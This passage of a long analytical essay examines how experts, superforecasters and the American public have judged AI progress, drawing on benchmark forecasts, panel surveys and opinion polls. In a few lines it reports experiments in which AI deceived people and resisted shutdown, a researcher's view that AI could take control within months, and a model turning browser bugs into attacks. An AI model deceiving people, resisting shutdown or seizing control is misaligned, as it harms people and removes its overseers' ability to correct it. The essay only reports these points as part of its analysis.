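| Time horizon at 80% success | 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 (experts) | 3.1 hours on 8 May 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

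FrontierMath is a set of several hundred math problems that might each take a doctoral student days, with answers that a computer can check. Experts forecast a score for 2030 that AI passed more than three years early. Only 23% of the experts had expected a score of 90% or more by 2030. Todd, who had argued in a March 2025 article that human-level AI might well arrive by 2030, predicted a score of 32% for the end of 2026, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025.

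The programming result is less reliable than it looks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, while Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025. The site keeps changing its problems, so the two figures may refer to different sets. A reader of the institute's post pointed out that its set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, and earlier models had solved three between them. Each problem is worth nearly seven percentage points, so the experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two problems. The forecast was too low on either figure, but only by a handful of problems.

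The time-horizon question is more revealing, because panellists had good data on the trend. They answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours. To reach only 3.4 hours by the end of December, it would have to double about every seven months. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published on 2 April, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated that METR's measure was doubling every four months, and Eli Lifland estimated every four and a half. At those rates, the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to between 5.5 and 6.4 hours by the end of the year.

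The median expert was therefore predicting a slowdown. That may have been a considered judgement, since trends do bend. But a new result arrived before the survey had even closed. On 8 May METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, with an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. (It was an unusually strong model for its date, so it should not set the trend alone.)

Todd writes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. This fits the 2022 tournament better than it fits the panel. Murphy and colleagues found that superforecasters and experts largely agreed, though experts expected slightly more progress. Superforecasters expected faster progress than experts on time horizons, however. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2028 as the superforecasters' median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% success,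 compared with 2030 for the experts and 2037 for the public.

Superforecasters also made fairly bold forecasts about the automation of their own skill. In the panel's fifth wave, their median forecast was that AI would beat the institute's forecasting test, ForecastBench, by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objects that the institute's short summary of this wave differs from the full report, so the number should be treated with some caution. In July 2026 the institute announced that AI had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the test. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports this and withdraws his view from a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He has since begun working with an AI forecasting company.

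A contest on Metaculus had a similar result. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points a question, a margin indistinguishable from luck. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been about 20 points. AI has caught up with the professionals but has not clearly beaten them, and the superforecasters' date of 2028 could still prove about right.

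### How far the panel has changed its mind

The panel has raised its expectations slightly. In the first survey wave, in the summer of 2025, and again in the eighth, panellists predicted how much AI would matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Credit cards are a 7 on this scale, electricity is an 8 and agriculture is a 9. Between the two waves, the average prediction rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters, from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public.

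The superforecasters changed their forecasts the most, closing about half of the gap between themselves and the experts. One would hope for this change from people who had been too low and were paying attention. Still, 74% of participants stayed within a point of their first answer, while 15% went up by more than that and 11% went down.

A small revision to this forecast doesn't prove that people ignored the evidence. The question is about AI's effect on society, so a panellist might come to think AI is much more capable and still expect it to spread slowly. The eighth wave also closed in May 2026, before that year's most famous mathematical results.

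The panel remains far more cautious than the heads of the leading AI companies, who predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. In the eighth wave, the median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100, and expected it in about 2050 if it did. Under the strict definition used, the AI had to outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

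Murphy and colleagues report that the average expert on the panel gave a 23% chance to a "rapid" scenario for 2030. This widely repeated figure deserves less weight because the question asked people to predict what the panel itself would say in 2030, rather than what would happen. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its account of this question after a reader found an error, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

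### Mathematics

The largest error concerns famous unsolved problems in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers who had published at top AI conferences, the median date for AI solving an open problem on the level of a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054, according to Todd. The Clay Mathematics Institute chose the seven Millennium Prize problems in 2000 as the most important in mathematics, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025.

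According to Todd, AI seems to have solved another open problem in September 2026, this one about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, though formally validating the result could take several years. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. The researchers had expected to wait 30 years, but seem to have waited less than two.

Other groups also underestimated AI progress, though by much less. The median expert on the panel gave a 10% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving less than 30% and another quarter more than 81%. Todd gave a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027, and calls that forecast "woefully off".

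Todd had a reason for his underestimate. He had expected a larger gap between hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and problems that need a new idea. In 2025 the best-known AI results in mathematics, including the Olympiad medal, were on problems that people had already solved. Those results didn't show whether AI could produce new ideas, so a low probability was defensible.

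In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted that AI would make this kind of advance, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Many experts would have leaned towards Marcus at the time, but the typical expert on the panel gave such an event a one-in-ten chance within about two years, which is unlikely but too probable to dismiss as fantasy.

Researchers' forecasts have not always been so inaccurate. In an earlier survey in the same series, 352 AI scientists predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. After the release of ChatGPT, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that overall they had got the pace "just right". The blog Planned Obsolescence, however, concluded that progress in language models in 2022 and 2023 had surprised most experts. Both verdicts can be true, because the 32 milestones covered much besides language, including folding laundry and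 playing the video game Angry Birds, neither of which AI had mastered by then.

### Forecasts that were close or too fast

The AI Digest, a website about AI trends, ran a survey around the start of 2025 in which 421 people predicted how AI would score on five benchmarks by the end of the year. Epoch AI analysed the results with the AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Kokotajlo and Lifland belong.

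| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Of the respondents' five forecasts, two were almost exactly right, one was too high and two were too low. The largest error was on hacking, where some respondents had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores because these would bring unwelcome scrutiny.

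Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. On each of the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of these ranges contained it, so the people who gave them had a good sense of how much they didn't know. But only about a third of respondents gave usable ranges, and they may have been more careful than the rest.

The median FrontierMath forecast looks perfect partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced a model, o3, that scored about 24%, up from 2%. According to *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*, this already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had responded before the announcement. The median of all the responses was 40%, but Epoch AI's figures suggest that the early ones were about 30 points too low and the later ones about 10 points too high.

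These respondents were also far from typical. Most came through social media and a newsletter, nearly three-quarters claimed some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Their optimism about AI does not appear to explain their accuracy, since the respondents who expected such machines only after 2030 did slightly better on the benchmarks, though the difference could easily be chance.

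Even this group badly underestimated revenue. It predicted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion at the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was months out of date. With the correct figure of about $6.4 billion, and the tripling that the more optimistic respondents expected, the forecast would have been about $19 billion, but revenue grew by a factor of 4.8. The group overestimated public concern, expecting 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem when only about 0.6% did.

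The AI Futures Project is best known for predicting faster AI progress than has occurred. Its scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025, describes AI taking over programming and then advancing to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later added that data up to July suggested 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) estimated the pace at 70% to 90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*.

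Lifland and Kokotajlo were grading their own predictions, and the result depends on the method used. Averaging over categories of prediction gives 65%, while averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, and the median prediction is 84%. They used the lowest of the three as their headline figure, which counts in their favour. Time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error.

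Some of the scenario's predictions were too fast. It had AI scoring 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. Its revenue prediction for OpenAI was slightly too low, at $18 billion compared with an actual figure of about $20 billion. Todd adds that the scenario showed the course of events its authors thought most likely, and that their median dates were later. Many things can cause delays, so a median forecast will often be later than the most likely one. Progress at 75% of the scenario's pace is therefore a smaller miss than it seems, and it is still much faster than most experts on the panel expected.

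Company leaders have also tended to expect advances too soon. Todd thinks they were off by only a little, and that anyone who expected what they promised in six months to take six to 18 would have done well. In AI Forecast Ledger's harsher assessment, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), four of the five prominent predictions settled by September had failed. The failures included Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The prediction of an Olympiad gold medal came true.

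The two judgements differ largely because the ledger scores predictions by their dates, so one that comes true four months late counts as wrong, just like one that never comes true. The ledger also consists of the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. Five cases are too few to settle the matter, but they show that people had grounds to discount the dates AI executives gave.

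### Forecasters bring their dates forward

During 2026 the AI Futures Project repeatedly moved its forecasts earlier. One of its milestones is the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. Kokotajlo moved his median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April, then to November 2027 in August. Lifland's median was still January 2030 in August, and he gave a one-in-ten chance that the milestone would come after 2070.

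The largest change came on 10 November, after METR estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical speed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI's own contribution made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at under 4%. All of them now think that AI will probably surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow it down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

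Others have changed their views too. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks very rapid progress could let AI take control within six to 12 months. Mowshowitz notes that many people remain sceptical.

These revisions show that some of the most bullish forecasters now think they were too cautious, but we can't yet tell whether they were, because the events in question haven't happened. The revisions also aren't independent evidence, since most of these people were reacting to the same METR report, which rests partly on data that Anthropic has kept secret. If the report's estimate of the speed-up is too high, many of the new dates will be too early.

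### Why a run of low forecasts proves less than it seems

The four AI questions in the 2022 tournament raise a similar problem. If they had been independent, the superforecasters' probability of all four outcomes would have been 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023, or about 1 in 32,000, which would make their view of AI look absurd. The experts' probability would have been about 1 in 500.

But the questions were not independent. Language models became better at nearly everything at once, so a person who failed to foresee that would get all four wrong. If one cause decided all the answers, the chance of all four outcomes could be as high as the smallest of the four probabilities, which for the superforecasters is 2.3%, or 1 in 43. The actual chance is somewhere between that and the figure for independent questions, but four questions are too few to determine exactly where.

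By a rough statistical formula, n questions with an average correlation of ρ with each other carry about as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. If the correlation were 0.8, a value chosen only for illustration, four questions would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Adding more benchmarks from the same years would barely help, because at that correlation even a hundred questions would be equivalent to fewer than 1.3. Forecasts made in different periods, including one in which AI progress disappointed people, would help more.

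Early scoring also biases the panel's record towards underestimation. A forecast that AI will reach 75% by 2030 can prove too low as early as 2026, if a model does better by then, but a forecast of 99% by 2030 can't prove too high until 2030. Someone who scores long-range forecasts early will therefore mostly find the ones that were too slow. The tournament and the AI Digest survey avoid this problem because their questions came due on fixed dates, and the AI Digest results are much more mixed.

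Benchmarks can also make a small error in timing look large. Scores tend to start near zero, climb steeply and then level off near 100%. On FrontierMath, the best score rose from about 40% to 94% in roughly nine months, or about six points a month. At that rate, a forecaster who is six months off will miss by about 36 points. When the actual score is near 100%, any large error must be an underestimate, because no forecast can exceed 100%.

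The choice of questions also affects the results. Most of these tests have answers that a computer can check, and AI companies train their models hardest on that kind of work. An analysis published by Open Philanthropy found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, the volume of research papers and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. A survey that asked only about benchmarks would have missed the overestimates.

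The evidence for underestimation is strongest for mathematics, programming and, more surprisingly, revenue, and weaker for AI's effects on the wider economy. Panellists expected AI to assist with about 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%, a fairly small miss. Most forecasters also predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic output or employment by now. Todd, who had predicted the same, counts that prediction as correct.

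## What do members of the public believe AI can do?

Americans are almost evenly divided over whether AI thinks better or worse than an ordinary person, and a large majority worry about AI. Pollsters ask about worry, trust and use far more often than about ability, and the answers are easy to mistake for beliefs about what AI can do. For instance, 84% of AI experts but only 44% of the American public expect AI to benefit medical care over the next 20 years, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s annual AI report finds a widening gap* (2026). The public may think AI is bad at medicine, or may expect hospitals and insurers to use capable AI badly.

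In the expert panel's surveys, the public forecast slower progress than the experts did. Evidence about what people think AI can do now comes from a few polls, nearly all American.

### Polls that ask about ability

In July 2026 the polling company YouGov asked 1,110 adult citizens whether AI can currently think better or worse than the average person. Of these, 33% said better, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. The margin of error was about four points, so it is unclear whether "better" or "worse" was the more common view.

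Respondents were just as divided on whether AI thinks better than the average college professor (30% said better, 29% worse), though a professor should be harder to beat. But 52% said AI thinks better than Donald Trump, and 51% said it thinks better than Joe Biden. Democrats were much more likely to rank AI above Republicans than above Democrats, and Republicans did the reverse. Many of these answers probably reflect respondents' opinions of the people rather than of AI.

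In YouGov's polling, opinions of AI's abilities vary by type of task. On factual knowledge, 44% of respondents rated AI better than people and 18% rated it worse. On complex reasoning, the figures were 33% and 28%. On creativity, 25% rated AI better and 37% rated it worse.

A year earlier, YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) used a stricter standard. The survey, run on 8–11 August 2025, asked 1,122 adult citizens how AI's ability compares "to people who do these things professionally" now, and how it will compare in a decade. The table leaves out those who said "about equal" or "not sure".

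| Task | Better now | Worse now | Better in a decade | Worse in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 22% | 57% | 14% |
| Creating software | 29% | 27% | 44% | 19% |
| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 39% | 34% | 27% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 43% | 32% | 32% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 54% | 23% | 42% |
| Customer service | 15% | 50% | 25% | 42% |
| Therapy | 11% | 58% | 16% | 51% |

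Most people expected some improvement, but not much. The driving figures look most like capability dismissal, because driverless taxis already had better safety records than human drivers. But those taxis ran in only a few cities, and a respondent may have been thinking of a professional driver on an icy country road. Judging AI to be worse than a professional is often fair in other fields too. In Epoch AI's trials of office work a year later, no model met the standard for an employee.

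In May 2023, Gallup and Bentley University asked 5,458 adults to compare AI with people on nine tasks. Bentley-Gallup's *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs* (2023) reports that 60% thought AI helped students with coursework at least as well as people did. But 68% thought it drove worse than people and 62% thought it gave worse medical advice, according to Tech.co's *Survey*. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that those two shares had fallen by seven and five points by 2026, which puts them at about 61% and 57%. Most of the change was toward rating AI about as good as a person, not better. The change is small for three years in which AI improved enormously, though ordinary users would have noticed the improvement more in areas other than driving and medical advice.

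The closest thing to a measure of public underestimation comes from a telephone poll of 1,397 adults on 19–23 March 2026. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 51% said AI was developing faster than they had expected, 38% about as fast and 8% not as fast. However, the poll relied on people's memories of what they had expected, which are unreliable. Someone surprised by the pace can also still underestimate what AI can do.

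People's confidence in spotting fakes is indirect evidence of what they believe AI can do, since anyone who expects to recognise an AI video must think AI can't yet make a perfect one. In August 2025, 42% of YouGov's respondents thought they could always or usually tell a video of a real person from one made by AI. In April 2026 it was 35% of 1,082 adult citizens, according to YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026). In Quinnipiac's March poll, 56% were very or somewhat confident that they could tell a real recording from a fake. The wording of the question seems to have affected the answers more than eight months of progress in AI video did.

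### What people have in mind when they answer

"AI" covers many different things, and most people do not think first of the most capable kind. On 17–23 February 2026, the Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults "what is the first type of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes to mind". *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that about three in ten named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*. The full results, in *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (Pew Research Center, 2026), show that less than half a percent named AI agents and less than half a percent named driverless cars.

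Someone who thinks of AI as a chatbot is likely to judge it by its answers to questions, and would have little reason to consider whether it can do a programming job that takes several hours. However, a person's first association with AI doesn't show everything they know about it.

Many people also have no recent experience to judge by. In the same Pew survey, 51% did not use chatbots. Of these non-users, 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason, and 45% gave distrust of the information chatbots provide. 67% of non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

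### A test of what people know

The most ambitious test of the public's knowledge of AI came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. The polling firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents saw 16 abilities and said whether AI already had each one, would gain it within some number of years, or never would.

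Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) classes 24% of respondents as highly knowledgeable about AI (12 to 16 correct answers), 61% as moderately knowledgeable (8 to 11) and 15% as having low knowledge (7 or fewer). Many knew that AI could recommend films and translate correctly, and that it could not run a successful company or feel genuine emotions. Just under half were right about whether it could deceive people, and fewer were right about whether it could act to prevent its own shutdown.

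Respondents lose marks for overestimating AI as well as for underestimating it, so a low score is not a measure of dismissal. Some of the answers that the pollsters marked as correct are also debatable. No test can settle whether a machine feels emotions. By 2025, researchers had seen AI deceive people and resist shutdown in experiments, but a respondent thinking of ordinary products might reasonably have said that it couldn't yet do either.

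Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey in which respondents who scored higher on knowledge were more cautious. Among high scorers, 71% thought that companies should never develop AI as good as human experts, or should do so only after confirming that people could control it and make it safe. The figure was 58% among moderate scorers and 45% among low scorers. The institute, which sponsored the survey, favors strong rules and presents the results as support for them.

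The link may have other explanations. High scorers were older (47% were at least 55) and better educated, and older people were more cautious in general. Careless respondents would also tend to score low and spread their policy answers more evenly across the options, which would produce a similar pattern even if knowledge had no effect. Some people did give contradictory answers. Among those who worked on AI, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach, but 52% supported unrestricted development, so at least a few must have backed both.

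Respondents who claimed the most knowledge of AI differed from those who demonstrated it on the test. Support for unrestricted development was 46% among self-described advanced or expert users, and 39% among both daily users and low scorers. Using AI often or feeling expert in it evidently doesn't mean someone knows the answers on this test.

Three-quarters of the survey's respondents thought that someone would develop expert-level AI, and two-thirds thought the same of superhuman AI. These expectations rose with the knowledge score, from 59% of low scorers to 86% of high scorers for expert-level AI. Only a minority flatly deny that powerful AI is coming, even if many people doubt what today's AI can do.

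### Who thinks AI is capable

Older Americans expect more of AI than younger ones do. In YouGov's 2025 survey, 52% of people aged 65 and over expected AI to be better than professional programmers within a decade, compared with 33% of those under 30. The figures for scientific research were 41% and 23%. The under-30s used AI more, so lack of experience doesn't explain their lower expectations. They may know its faults better, or their dislike of AI may lower their estimate of its abilities.

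Expectations also rise with income. In the same survey, 61% of people with family incomes of $100,000 or more expected AI to beat professional programmers, compared with 40% of those below $50,000. Education is harder to judge because YouGov did not break its results down that way. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 53% of high scorers had a college education, compared with 22% of low scorers.

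Republicans rate AI's abilities more highly than Democrats do. In July 2026 they were more likely to say that AI thinks better than most of the people on YouGov's list, and in 2025 half of them expected it to beat programmers within a decade, compared with 43% of Democrats. Yet low scorers on the knowledge test leaned Republican. These results can both be true because YouGov measured how highly people rated AI, while the knowledge test measured how often they were right about it, including about its limits and dangers.

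In YouGov's 2026 poll, frequent users also rated AI more highly on facts, reasoning and creativity than people who rarely or never use it. People may learn what AI can do by using it, but those who already think AI is good are also more likely to use it.

A Morning Consult poll found much larger differences between heavy users and everyone else, though on other subjects. It surveyed 1,501 adults online on 27–30 May 2026, 18% of whom used AI several times a day. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that 58% of these heavy users had acted on AI's advice in the past week without checking it elsewhere, compared with about a quarter of all adults. That implies about 18% of everyone else had done so. Heavy users also trusted the heads of AI companies over Congress on regulation, by 44% to 34%, while the public as a whole preferred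 Congress.

These results concern trust and behaviour, and Morning Consult's published findings include no question about what AI can do. About a third of daily users always checked AI's answers against another source, twice the share among all adults, so not all heavy users accept its answers uncritically. The network released the poll on the day of a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Nvidia, and it shares the detailed tables only with journalists.

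The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center has better data on use. It surveyed 1,330 adults in February and March 2026, and 1,320 in June and July, most of them the same people. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) groups respondents by how often they had used AI in the past month. The first row comes from the earlier survey and the others from the later one.

| Expected effect of AI over ten years | Non-users | Light users | Heavy users |
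|---|---|---|---|
| Good for medical research | 31% | 52% | 72% |
| Bad for the United States overall | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Bad for employment and jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Bad for privacy and data security | 68% | 69% | 69% |

The gap between heavy users and other people is largest on medical research, the item that depends most on AI's abilities. There is no gap on jobs or privacy. Heavy users seem to expect more from AI without being any less worried about these two harms.

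### People also expect too much

People both overestimate and underestimate what AI can do. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three preregistered studies, with 2,691 participants, of how much time people thought a chatbot would save on small tasks. The 24 tasks included adding 27 to 56 and naming five Olympic medallists, and a person could do any of them alone in under five minutes.

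One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and another did them, either alone or with a chatbot. The first group predicted that AI would save 55.7 seconds per task on average. It saved 7.5 seconds, which could be due to chance. On the easier version of each task, AI made people about 10 seconds slower.

People predicted fairly well how long tasks would take them alone, but they underestimated the time with AI, guessing 43 seconds when it took 86. They spent over half of that time writing the prompt. Using AI did not correct this mistake. People who had first done two tasks with AI chose it for 44.5% of later easy tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had started out working alone, and they became more inclined to think AI was faster.

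This overestimates AI's usefulness, not its ability. A chatbot can add 27 and 56, but typing the question takes longer than doing the sum. So someone could make this mistake and still underestimate what AI can do with a hard problem. Yu and colleagues did not test that, and their results come from very short tasks in a chat window.

### Why people fear AI and doubt it

Several polls in the autumn of 2026 found widespread concern about AI. On 16–17 September, CNN and the polling firm SSRS asked 1,206 adults about the possibility that AI might one day surpass human intelligence, and 88% were concerned while 12% were excited, according to the Korean journalist 김's *미국인 10명 중 9명 "AI, 기대보다 우려* (2026). CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but they wanted to slow its development rather than stop it.

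*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. 30% wanted AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In an October AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI was developing too fast (Scripps News, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). Pew had found 63% in February.

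Many people fear AI even though they think it drives badly and gives poor medical advice. These views can be consistent, because the questions about fear are mostly about future AI, while the questions about ability are mostly about present AI. A person can also be concerned about something unlikely, and the CNN question did not measure whether people thought AI would surpass human intelligence.

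Many of the harms people fear could come from mediocre AI. In Pew's February survey, for example, 71% expected AI to make their personal information less secure. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents acting by themselves. Three-quarters had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Fear of losing jobs to AI is closer to a belief about what AI can do, though an employer can replace workers with something worse but cheaper. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over 20 years. But when Quinnipiac asked employed people in March about their own jobs, only 30% were concerned that AI might make those jobs obsolete. The two answers are compatible, because most workers would keep their jobs even if one in ten disappeared, but they also resemble the views of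 the Denver residents who accepted that a flood was coming but thought it would miss their house.

Public concern has not closely followed AI's abilities. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It was 52% again in June 2026, after three years of rapid progress.

### Are the fearful and the doubtful the same people?

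If 73% of adults fear that AI could threaten human survival and about 61% think it drives worse than people, then at least 73 + 61 − 100 = 34% hold both views, assuming that the two polls describe the same population. Only 29% think AI is worse at thinking than the average person, so the share of adults who hold that view and also fear AI could be anywhere between 2% and 29%.

In comparisons by party and by age, the group with the lower opinion of AI's abilities is also more negative about AI. Democrats rate AI's abilities lower than Republicans do, and 53% of them called its risks very serious in September, compared with 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). People under 30 expected less of AI than people over 65 did in 2025, and in Annenberg's summer survey 47% of the younger group expected it to be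 bad for the country, compared with 30% of the older group. This doesn't prove that the same individuals hold both views, since the worried Democrats may be the ones who think AI is powerful.

The knowledge test results suggest the opposite. Among high scorers, 79% thought the possible extinction of humanity was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with only 48% of low scorers. However, the test gave credit for knowing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down. Both facts are alarming, so people who know them may be more afraid than people who simply think AI is clever.

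Many people who use AI worry about it too. In August 2026, 48% of daily users were worried, compared with half of all Americans, according to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). In Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned, compared with 31% of those who said they knew hardly anything. Those who said they knew a great deal were also more likely to be excited, by 44% to 12%.

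### What no survey has measured

No published survey of a representative sample appears to cover the abilities that matter most in late 2026, such as finishing a programming job that would take a professional a day, or solving a mathematical problem that no human has solved. Asking whether AI "thinks better" than a professor is a poor substitute, because no result could show that the answer is wrong.

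No published survey records what the same person believes AI can do, how sure they are, how much they fear it and what they have done to prepare. Without this, nobody can say how many Americans dismiss AI's abilities or whether those people are less prepared. Asking which AI model each person last used, and when, would also help, since a poor opinion may be an accurate memory of an old product. Annenberg's panel, which interviewed 1,241 people twice in 2026, would suit such a study well, but it asked them what effects they expected from AI, not what they thought AI could do.

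## When is doubt about AI capability reasonable?

Doubt about what AI can do is reasonable when it rests on a reason that fits the current evidence and the doubter would drop it if the evidence changed. The best case for doubt is that past predictions of human-level AI failed, the companies that announce new abilities profit when people believe them, an AI can score well on benchmarks without being very useful, and powerful technologies take decades to change an economy.

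### Seventy years of missed dates

AI researchers have expected early success since the field began. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave the field its name, hoped for significant progress from a "2-month, 10-man" effort (Narayanan and Kapoor, *AI as Normal Technology*, Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025). In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do any human work within 20 years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating AI within a generation.

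Narayanan and Kapoor compare the field to a climber who keeps reaching false summits. Researchers once assumed that a machine that could converse like a person, and so pass the Turing test, could also do a wide range of complex work. Language models can now arguably pass the test, but they only weakly meet that expectation. Today's apparent last step, such as learning from a few examples as people do, may also turn out to be many steps.

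Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude idea of how large the discount should be. If something has not happened for n years, and we know nothing else about it, the chance that it happens in the next m years is m ÷ (n + m + 1). After seventy years without human-level AI, the chance that it arrives in the next ten would be 10 ÷ 81, or about 12%.

But the rule ignores other evidence, and would give the same 12% if AI had made no progress since 1956. Suppose, for illustration, that recent results are five times as likely if human-level AI is less than ten years away as if it is not. The odds then rise from 10:71 to 50:71, which raises the probability from 12% to about 41%. People who disagree about AI mostly disagree about how large that factor is, and the failures of the 1960s have little bearing on it.

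The early predictions were also wrong mainly about timing. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, 29 years after Simon and Newell's deadline, and AI began solving famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. These errors are a reason to distrust anyone's timetable, including a sceptic's. The researchers who in 2024 expected such results to take decades overestimated the wait.

### Who profits from belief

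In *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026), Emily Bender argues that salesmanship in the field goes back to its name, because the Dartmouth organisers needed a label that would appeal to a funder. She argues that the label still helps sellers present unrelated programs as one technology that can do everything from protein folding to chess.

The financial stakes are now far larger. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) questioned METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. The article appeared two days before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, when the company was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Besides the redactions in METR's report, Salvaggio points out that Anthropic commissioned it and that METR has close ties to the industry it monitors.

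These are good reasons to give Anthropic's word less weight. If a company would announce a breakthrough whether or not it had made one, the announcement is not evidence for or against the breakthrough. By Bayes' rule, a listener should then consider the breakthrough just as likely as before.

However, much of the evidence can be checked without trusting the company that published it. A computer-checked proof is valid whatever its owner's financial interests, and anyone can run a program that an AI has written. Companies also publish details that weaken their own headline results. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview could turn bugs in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, in a test version that lacked some of the browser's defences. Nearly all the successes relied on two bugs that Firefox's developers had since fixed. Without those two bugs,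 the rate fell to 4.4%. The 72% figure alone would have led readers to overestimate the model, but they would have missed the correction if they had ignored the report because of its source.

### From a test score to a job

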